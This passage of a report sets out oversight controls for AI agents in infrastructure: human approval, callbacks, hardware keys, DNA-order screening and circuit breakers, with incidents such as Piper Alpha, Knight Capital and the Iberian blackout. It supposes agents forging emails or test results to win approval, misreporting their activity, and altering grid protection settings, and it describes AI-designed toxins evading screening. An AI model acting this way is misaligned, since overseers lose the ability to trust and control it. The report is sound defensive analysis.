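An infrastructure trade group responded by advising chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test how they would recover (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). A waterworks that can run without its cloud provider is protected whether the provider suffers an attack, a bad update or a cut cable, so the cost of preparing is easier to justify than if preparation helped only in a rare attack.

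### What isolation costs

Isolating a plant's network removes some protection as well as some danger. The Australian Signals Directorate lists three risks: systems miss security updates, outsiders can see less of what is happening, and staff rely more on USB drives. The machines that check those drives for malicious code may also stop receiving updates. After three months disconnected, a plant could be more vulnerable when it reconnects than it was before.

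Losing monitoring matters most to small utilities that pay another company to watch their networks. Once they cut the link, that company can no longer warn them about an intruder who was already inside. An outbound data diode could keep sending monitoring data to the company, though the company would have to telephone the plant with its advice. A diode also costs money, and Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that many utilities, smaller ones especially, lack the staff and resources to strengthen their defences.

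Staffing is probably the tightest limit. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a site around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, even before allowing for illness and holidays. If the waterworks had ten pumping stations that normally ran unattended, it would need more than forty extra people to staff them all. Visiting each station twice a day would take far fewer, but a fault could then go unnoticed for hours. Outside help may be scarce too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that in a crisis, operators will compete for the same suppliers, repair specialists, fuel and chemicals.

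Better equipment can reduce the number of people needed to run a disconnected plant. In ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, calls for federal money to help water facilities operate safely when digital systems fail, through measures such as manual controls and physical safety mechanisms. For example, a mechanical float valve can stop a tank from overflowing without anyone having to keep checking the level.

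Manual skill is harder to buy in an emergency, and AI is likely to weaken it. If an agent chooses the doses at a water plant for two years, operators who used to choose them every day get almost no practice, and new employees may never have done it. Some abilities fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had airline pilots fly a simulator without their usual automation. The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A water operator might similarly remember how to set the pump but not which dose suits muddy water.

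The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and to test their backup systems routinely. The waterworks could switch the agent off for one day a month and let staff choose the doses, sometimes in bad weather, when the choice is difficult. As the agent improves, these practice days will seem more wasteful, because the staff will do the job worse than the agent. But if the utility stops practising, it may eventually be unable to disconnect the agent without endangering the water supply, even when the agent has gone wrong.

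## Approval before dangerous actions: second persons, permits, locks and order screening

A plant cannot block every dangerous action, because some are necessary. Engineers have to load new programs into controllers, technicians have to restart pumps after repairs, and finance staff have to pay new suppliers. An interlock cannot distinguish these necessary actions from harmful ones, so organisations require someone else to approve them. An approver can consider things that no sensor measures, such as a contractor working beside the pump. But approval works only if the approver has accurate information and enough time, and an AI agent can make the information less accurate and leave less time to decide.

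### Two people and coded locks

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present at many stages of work on nuclear weapons, in case one makes a mistake or turns malicious. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the US Air Force wants to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". In American missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, so an officer who ignores the rule still can't launch alone.

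The two-person rule fails if both people agree to break it, or if somebody else seizes the weapon. Around 1960, American officials worried about nuclear weapons stationed at allied bases in Europe with few American guards. They introduced the *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps a weapon's arming circuits disabled until someone enters a code that the crew doesn't normally have. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, describes these links as part of a network of technical and procedural controls. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, which prevents repeated guessing.

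The military also wanted its weapons ready for immediate use, and locks cause delay. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force for years kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

The waterworks could use both ideas to protect its dosing controller. Two engineers would have to approve any new program, and the controller would accept only programs signed with a key that the utility keeps in a safe. The AI agent could then write a program but not install it. Approval from two accounts means approval by two people only as long as no agent can use both accounts. If busy engineers let the agent handle routine approvals in their names, programs no longer get a second check, even though the written rule still requires one.

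### Permits, padlocks and change reviews

Many industrial accidents happen because one team doesn't know what another has done. A *permit to work* is a document that authorises named people to do a particular job on particular equipment for a limited time, and lists the precautions they must take. It should prevent an operator from starting a machine that a maintenance crew has taken apart.

*Lockout* enforces this physically. A worker switches the machine off, puts a padlock on the switch or valve that isolates it, releases any stored pressure or electric charge, and then tries to start the machine to check that it can't. Everyone who works on the machine adds their own padlock and keeps the key, so it can't restart until the last person has finished. *Tagout* uses a warning label instead, which works only if people read and obey it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, estimates that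 compliance with its lockout and tagout rules prevents 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year. Padlocks should work as well when an AI agent runs the plant, since no software command can remove one.

*Management of change* is a review required before anyone alters equipment, procedures or software. The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, which killed 28 people, shows why it is needed. Staff had removed a damaged reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that no suitably qualified engineer had designed or checked, and the pipe failed about two months later. A new version of the waterworks agent's model should go through the same review, even though the agent uses the same screens and account as before.

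### Piper Alpha

Occidental, which operated the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea, had a permit system. On 6 July 1988, maintenance staff removed a pressure safety valve from one of two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas. They covered the opening with a metal disc. According to SHP, the work on the pump and its valve required separate permits, and the valve work was unfinished at the evening shift change.

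That night the other pump stopped, and the operators tried to restart the one under maintenance. According to BTW Media, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that condensate had probably leaked from the disc. It ignited at about 22:00, and the fire spread to large gas pipelines connected to the platform. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) puts the financial losses at about £2 billion.

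One permit recorded that the valve was missing, but the operators who needed to know had not seen it. Occidental's procedure called for maintenance and operations staff to inspect the work site and sign off permits together. According to the blog moonmetrix, both groups were busy with handovers at the same hour, so maintenance staff began signing alone and leaving the permit in the control room. Cullen found that the platform had no clear procedure for shift handovers and that people frequently ignored the permit system, according to Energy Voice's summary of his findings. A padlock on the pump's power supply, with the key held by whoever was repairing the valve, would probably have prevented the restart regardless of what the night shift believed.

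Software could prevent some failures like this one. A program that compared each restart request with every open permit for the same equipment would have found the missing valve, provided someone had entered the permit correctly. AI agents also create new handovers. When a long task passes from one agent or session to the next, the new one has only the information that the previous one recorded. If the waterworks agent does not record that a technician has opened a dosing line, the next session may request a restart of the pump, and the request will look routine to the person approving it.

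### What a human approver adds

A human approver can refuse an AI agent's request and can contribute knowledge that the agent lacks. Waiting for approval also limits how fast the agent can act. Much of the value of approval depends on the approver having a separate source of information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. At the waterworks, an approver who reads only the agent's summary can check whether the proposed dose makes sense given that summary, but must also read the chlorine probe to check the state of the water.

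Even well-informed people often show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a language model. One group got sound advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

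Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions from an AI system, but not enough. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%.

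Evidence on how well people screen an AI agent's requests to act is newer and thinner than the evidence on medical advice. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested people who supervised an agent that sometimes tried to do more than it should. In the group asked to approve each action as it came up, 34 people each saw seven overreaching actions, and together they approved 96 of the 238 (40.3%). Approval stopped most of the overreach, but a plant could not rely on a protection layer that fails four times in ten. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who set standing permissions beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions one at a time, though the size of the difference is uncertain because only 16 people in that sample set standing permissions.

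Several remedies are available, but each takes time. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, so the approver could work out a dose first and then compare it with the agent's. That removes much of the labour saving that justified using the agent. Explanations and other aids may help less than hoped. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgments with help from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is difficult to help such people meaningfully.

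### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose the waterworks agent sends one reviewer 400 requests a day, and one of them is harmful. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each request. An attentive reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and a hurried one catches 30%. The table shows the results over a year for this arrangement and three others.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests approved in a year |
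|---|---|---|
| One attentive reviewer | 90% | 37 |
| One hurried reviewer | 30% | 256 |
| Two hurried reviewers who judge independently | 51% | 179 |
| Two hurried reviewers, the second of whom copies the first | 30% | 256 |
| One attentive reviewer who sees only the 20 riskiest requests | 86% | 53 |

The last row assumes that the utility's rules include the harmful request among the 20 riskiest on 95% of days. The reviewer then has 24 minutes for each of the 20. Even if the rules included it on only a third of days, the result would equal that of one hurried reviewer who sees all 400. The other 380 requests would go through without human review, so they would have to be requests that fixed limits can make safe, such as small dose changes.

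The reviewer is unlikely to stay attentive all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's prompts stop paying close attention. Refusing requests is also discouraging. A reviewer who wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless requests will make about eight mistaken refusals a day and at most one correct one, and colleagues will soon complain about the delays.

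Rare dangers are also harder to spot than common ones. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Harmful requests at the waterworks are rarer still, at one in 400. A safer agent would make them even rarer, so the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of those that remained.

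Airports deal with this problem by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. The waterworks could also insert harmful test requests, which the system would discard even if the reviewer approved them. This would keep the reviewer alert and measure the catch rate, which the utility would otherwise have to guess. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing and effectiveness need direct evaluation.

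*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every step of a long task. It recommends setting approval points according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and relaxing them for agents that have proved reliable. Reversibility is a useful test, because an operator can undo a change to a maintenance schedule but can't take back water that people have drunk. Relaxing approvals because an agent has a good record is riskier. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and none is harmful, its true rate of harmful requests could still be as high as one in 330, at the 95% confidence level. At 400 requests a day, that would be more than one harmful request daily. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way after the checks stop.

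### Approvers who are deceived

In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a request for secret payments, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious until joining a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. Fraudsters had fabricated all of them from existing video and audio. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

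The employee sensibly looked for confirmation from other people, but the fraudsters supplied the confirmation as well as the request. An AI agent seeking approval could do the same by forging an email from the maintenance team or altering a test result, and a system more persuasive than human fraudsters would be more dangerous still.

An approver can catch a forged request with a *callback*, which means contacting the supposed requester through a number from the company's own directory, never one that came with the request. A call to the real chief financial officer would have stopped the Hong Kong fraud before the first transfer. Similarly, a waterworks operator who gets an unusual dosing request should phone the laboratory instead of opening the attached laboratory report. Callbacks fail if an intruder can edit the directory or answer the phone, so the directory should be stored where the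 agent can't write to it.

A *waiting period* delays an approved action so that somebody has time to object. A bank might hold the first payment to any new account for 24 hours and notify a second person immediately. Fraudsters try to avoid the wait by claiming urgency, but some requests really are urgent. The waterworks could let staff skip the wait for actions that make the plant safer and are easy to reverse, such as stopping the caustic soda pump, but require it before raising a maximum dose.

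A *hardware key* is a small physical device that holds a secret code and uses it to approve a login or a transaction, usually when its owner touches it. Software can't copy the code or touch the device, so a stolen password is not enough on its own. In the Hong Kong case, a rule that large payments also needed the chief financial officer's key would have stopped the payments, because whoever impersonated the officer on the video call could not touch a key in Britain. A key held by the employee would not have stopped them, because the employee intended to make the payments.

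Several people with hardware keys can still approve the wrong thing if they all look at the same false screen. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign transfers from its reserves with hardware keys. The thieves had tampered with the website that displayed the transfers, so the signers saw an ordinary payment while their devices signed something else. A device with its own screen that shows the amount and recipient in readable form helps prevent this. A key for approving chemical doses should likewise display the dose, taken from the command that will go to the controller rather than the agent's description.

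### Banks as approvers

A company whose staff or computers can no longer be trusted may still have to go through outsiders who can refuse its requests. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent 35 payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account. The instructions carried valid credentials and totalled about $951 million.

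The New York bank paid five of the 35 orders, worth $101 million in total, and held back the other 30. A bank further along the chain queried one of the five, a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka, because "foundation" was misspelled as "fandation" in the recipient's name, and Bangladesh Bank got that money back. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos. Intermediaries stopped about 91% of the money the thieves asked for.

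Luck played a large part in limiting the theft. Some of the instructions named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and the New York bank looked more closely because "Jupiter" also appeared on a sanctions list. With AI, the thieves would have avoided the spelling mistake. Checks that don't depend on an attacker's carelessness are more promising, such as a rule that holds any large payment from a central bank to a private individual until someone calls the sender to confirm it. The thieves also planned around ordinary supervision by disabling the printer that recorded transfers in Dhaka and striking just before a weekend, so the bank's staff were slow to notice.

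Intermediaries use separate computers and staff, so an intruder in one bank does not automatically control the next. But they know less than the customer, and they lose business if they refuse too often. An AI agent that buys chemicals or equipment for a plant would face similar outside checks whenever a supplier asks who is ordering and why.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biology laboratories often order DNA from companies instead of making it themselves, so these companies can refuse orders that would help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin from a design. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically. Companies developed screening software for voluntary use a few years later.

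A supplier of synthetic nucleic acids screens both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews close matches. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose is plausible. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the checks complement each other because the risk depends on the buyer and the purpose as well as on the sequence. For example, a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

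Screening software does well on ordinary sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that when NIST sent test sequences to the makers of several tools without revealing which were dangerous, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones. False alarms remain a burden because real attempts are so rare. In Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. If a supplier handled 100,000 orders a year and wrongly flagged 1% of them, its staff would review 1,000 false alarms a year and might never see a real threat.

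#### The test against AI-designed proteins

The screening software looks for resemblance to known dangers, so researchers at Microsoft and several screening organisations tested whether AI could produce harmful designs that the software would miss. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used openly available design software to generate variants of 72 harmful proteins. Science News reported about 76,000 variants. The researchers made none of the proteins, so it is unclear whether the variants would be harmful.

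The tools recognised nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of them. The research team then worked with the suppliers on a software fix. Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72% after the fix, while *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives 97%. The two figures probably cover different sets of variants, since the fix worked best on those most likely to keep the original protein's function. The higher figure matters more for safety because a toxin that no longer works poses little threat.

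In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four repaired tools on short pieces of DNA. Two could reliably recognise pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Of the others, one missed many dangerous pieces and one wrongly flagged many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The study also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggested that it is hard to use current design software to produce proteins that both function and go undetected by the repaired tools.

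The fix came before any known attack, which is unusual in security. But Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design software improves, and to fail if that software can produce working proteins that look very little like known ones. Screening would work better with software that predicts what a sequence does, though no such software was ready for routine use in July 2026.

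#### What the law requires in late 2026

Until recently, screening in the United States was voluntary. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a federal policy of 5 November 2026 will require recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers on a public list. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a NIST-verified tool. They must also report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

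The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. It also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, which makes a supplier's approval work much like an interlock. The exception is limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

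The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the requirement, and NTI urges Congress to merge them into one law that covers every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with American DNA manufacturers, backed mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

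Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the November policy and pointed out further gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not apply to the many benchtop machines already in use, and that researchers can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

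The European Commission has also put screening into a biotechnology bill, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes screening initiatives in Britain and New Zealand and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. Until they do, a buyer refused by one supplier can try another in a country with looser rules.

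If sequence matching becomes less reliable, suppliers will have to rely more on verifying their customers' identities. AI can forge a laboratory's website and correspondence as easily as it forged the faces on the Hong Kong call, so a supplier that checks only the documents a customer sends would repeat the mistake of the employee on that call. The supplier could instead call the institution's biosafety office on an independently listed number before shipping a flagged order.

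## Circuit breakers for failures faster than people can follow

Even a quick approver needs several seconds to read a request, and a callback takes minutes. In that time, a faulty program at a stockbroker can send thousands of orders, and a power grid can collapse. The first response to failures that spread this fast has to be automatic. A *circuit breaker* automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. The name comes from the switch in a house's electrical panel, but stock markets and power grids use breakers too. Unlike a trip inside a plant, which protects one process, these larger breakers respond to the combined behaviour of many participants.

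Whoever designs a breaker has to choose what to measure, where to set the limit, what to disconnect, and who may reset it.

| Breaker | What it measures | Limit | What it disconnects | Who resets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House wiring | Current in one circuit | The most the wire can safely carry | That circuit | The householder, by hand |
| US stock market | Fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, since the previous close | 7%, 13% and 20% | Trading in all shares and share options | The exchanges, after 15 minutes or on the next trading day |
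| Order limit at a trading firm | Value of the firm's orders and holdings | An amount the firm can afford to lose | The firm's new orders | The firm's risk managers |
| Load shedding on a power grid | Frequency of the current | Several steps below normal | Blocks of customers | The grid operator, once there is enough power |

The limit is usually the hardest thing to choose. If it is too tight, the breaker trips when nothing is wrong, and if it is too loose, the breaker misses real failures. American stock exchanges have made both mistakes.

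### Stock-market halts since 1988

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell 22.6%. The exchanges introduced market-wide halts the following year and have changed the limits several times since. The history below comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (MWCB Working Group, 2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

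| Rules adopted | First limit | Second limit | Third limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | None | No halts |
| January 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | None | Two halts on 27 October 1997 |
| April 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% | No halt in the crash of 6 May 2010 |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% | Four halts in March 2020 |

The early limits were fixed numbers of points, so they became tighter as share prices rose. By October 1997, a fall of 350 points was only 4.5% of the index, and the index had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market's regulator, found little evidence that sellers had been running out of buyers. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first limit at 10%.

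That limit was too loose for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules did not allow a first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. But at about 2:45 p.m., after a rapid 5% fall, the Chicago futures exchange CME automatically paused trading in its main S&P 500 contract for five seconds. The recovery began at about the same time. The timing suggests that a halt can be very short when most traders are computers, though it doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

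After the flash crash, the exchanges lowered the limits, shortened the halts and allowed them until 3:25 p.m. They also began measuring market declines by the broader S&P 500 instead of the Dow. Because a single share can collapse while the index barely moves, regulators added breakers for individual shares. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains that the current version, Limit Up-Limit Down, blocks trades in a share after a large, sudden price move. Trades at normal prices can continue, so a breaker tripped by mistake does less harm than a full halt would.

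Under the current market-wide rules, software checks the S&P 500 once a second. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After a 15-minute halt, the exchange that lists a share reopens it with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

The pandemic set off the 7% halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On 16 March it came one second after the market opened. The system stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, but CME still relied on people, who learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime, and software could have kept selling during that delay.

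It is unclear whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they calmed the market, mainly because quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed, but prices might have settled anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening, but also brought buyers back to the shares that had fallen hardest. All four halts may have been false trips. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees no obvious sign that the market had stopped working and thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

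### Knight Capital: limits at a single firm

A market-wide breaker does not protect a firm from its own software. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the exchanges. That server still held old code that no longer detected when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

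On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders, Knight Capital's system made four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second. The purchases and sales nearly balanced, so they would have had little effect on a broad index, and the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip.

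A *pre-trade limit* checks each order before it leaves the firm and blocks any that would take the total past a set amount. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account collecting the unexplained trades, but had not connected it to a system that could block orders. If the holdings grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. At that rate, a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped the trading within about a minute and a half. Knight could also have detected the fault by comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it, since each customer order was producing about 19,000 trades.

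Instead, the firm relied on people watching a screen. The screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them.

Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. A *kill switch*, which cuts off a program's orders all at once, would have let them look for the cause without losing more money. But someone has to be willing to use it, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect. A good kill switch would also let staff cancel outstanding orders and sell unwanted shares, because a firm that is completely cut off still holds its losing positions.

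An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic limits, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC (2013), which fined the firm $12 million, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake by testing every existing limit without checking whether the agents can act through a route that has no limits.

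### How power grids shed load

A power grid has to produce as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators take on its load and begin to slow down. This lowers the frequency of the current, which is normally 50 cycles a second in Europe. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

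*Automatic load shedding* interrupts this by disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. Devices in substations measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers in steps. Suppose a grid supplying 30,000 megawatts loses 3,000, and each step disconnects 5% of demand. The first step removes 1,500 megawatts. If the frequency keeps falling, the second removes another 1,500, and supply matches demand again. The operator reconnects customers when more generation is available.

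A fall in frequency can be measured anywhere on a connected grid, so each load-shedding device can act on its own measurement without a message from a control room. An AI system that took over the control room could not prevent load shedding by blocking messages, but it might be able to change the settings of any device it could reach over a network.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Load shedding worked as planned on 28 April 2025, but Spain and Portugal still lost power. The problem was voltage, which depends on different conditions than frequency does. Part of the current in a grid flows back and forth without delivering energy, which engineers call *reactive power*. Lightly loaded lines produce it, raising the voltage, and generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it to bring the voltage back down.

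*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence of events. Experts from countries the blackout had not affected led the panel.

- At 12:32:57, with voltage already rising, 355 megawatts of generation in Granada disconnected.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 megawatts across five provinces.
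- At 12:33:19, the frequency fell and the peninsula lost its synchronism with the rest of Europe.
- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

The whole sequence took 24 seconds. Generators have breakers that disconnect them when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. But many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and set off breakers at other power stations.

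The load-shedding devices then disconnected pumps and districts in both countries. They were designed for a shortage of power, and the cascade was already under way by the time the frequency fell. Disconnecting customers also takes load off the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, so the shedding probably raised the voltage further. *The SO presents its report* (2025), from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, likewise found that the defence systems activated as planned but could not contain this kind of incident.

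Spain's operators connected shunt reactors by hand and were too slow to help. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's final report, Spanish voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds, so no voltage violation was recorded even though high voltage caused the blackout.

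The two investigations differ in emphasis. Red Eléctrica says the first generators disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and that other power stations failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. The ENTSO-E panel also found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. But it identified no single cause, and some of the factors it listed, such as the manual reactors, were outside the generators' control. Spain's voltage limit of 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, also left little margin before generators disconnected.

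The panel recommends reviewing the generators' protection settings, controlling voltage more actively and updating the defence plans to cover fast changes in voltage. The necessary technology already exists, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. It is harder to check how thousands of breakers with different owners behave together, because a setting that is sensible for one solar farm can be dangerous if every solar farm uses it.

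### The magnet effect

A breaker can also cause trouble before it trips if people expect it to trip and change their behaviour. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The breaker tripped on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities withdrew it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility, and did not stabilise the market.

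The proposed explanation is the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a breaker. Investors who expect a halt know they cannot sell during it, whatever the news. Some therefore sell early, which pushes the price closer to the limit and gives others a reason to sell too. In the model, volatility rises faster and faster as the price nears the limit. Trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 was broadly consistent with this.

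Other evidence suggests that breakers do not pull prices toward their limits. WFE, the stock exchanges' international trade body, found that traders in March 2020 tended to hold back just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that after each 7% halt the index fell further, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached the 13% limit. Both groups represent organisations that run the breakers. The March 2020 record is also a weak test of the 7% limit, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a gradual pull to appear. Rising volatility near a limit does not show that the limit caused it either, because markets are turbulent during large falls with or without a breaker.

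The effect is probably real but depends heavily on the design. China in 2016 and the United States in October 1997 both had a tight first limit and a second limit not far beyond it that ended trading for the day. When trading reopened after the first halt, investors therefore had a good reason to sell at once. A short pause, with the next limit much further away, gives them less reason to hurry.

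Several breakers on the same market can also reinforce one another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied shares that had their own price ceilings. By one measure, those ceilings pulled prices toward them six times as strongly when the market index was within 3% of its own limit, though the sample was small.

According to Vereckey, Chen advises setting wider limits in markets that normally move a lot, and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes volatility as one such measure. In its mathematical model, a halt triggered by volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered by a price level.

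### Breakers for groups of AI agents

AI agents can act as quickly as Knight's servers and, like Spain's generators, can all respond to the same signal at once. Suppose 50 water utilities in one region each let an agent decide when to run the pumps that fill their tanks, and each utility's pumps use 4 megawatts. When the price of electricity drops, all 50 agents start their pumps within the same minute, and demand on the regional grid jumps by 200 megawatts even though no utility has exceeded its own limit.

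A breaker for the group should measure the total change in pumping power with the grid's electricity meters, because a faulty or deceptive agent could misreport its own activity, even though agents' reports would be easier to collect. Where agents do office work, the breaker could measure money spent, accounts created, messages between agents or new copies started. Gross activity is a better measure than the net result, as Knight's nearly balanced trades showed.

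The limit might be a change of 40 megawatts a minute. It would need regular revision, because a limit chosen for 50 agents will be too tight for 500, just as the Dow's fixed limits became too tight when share prices rose.

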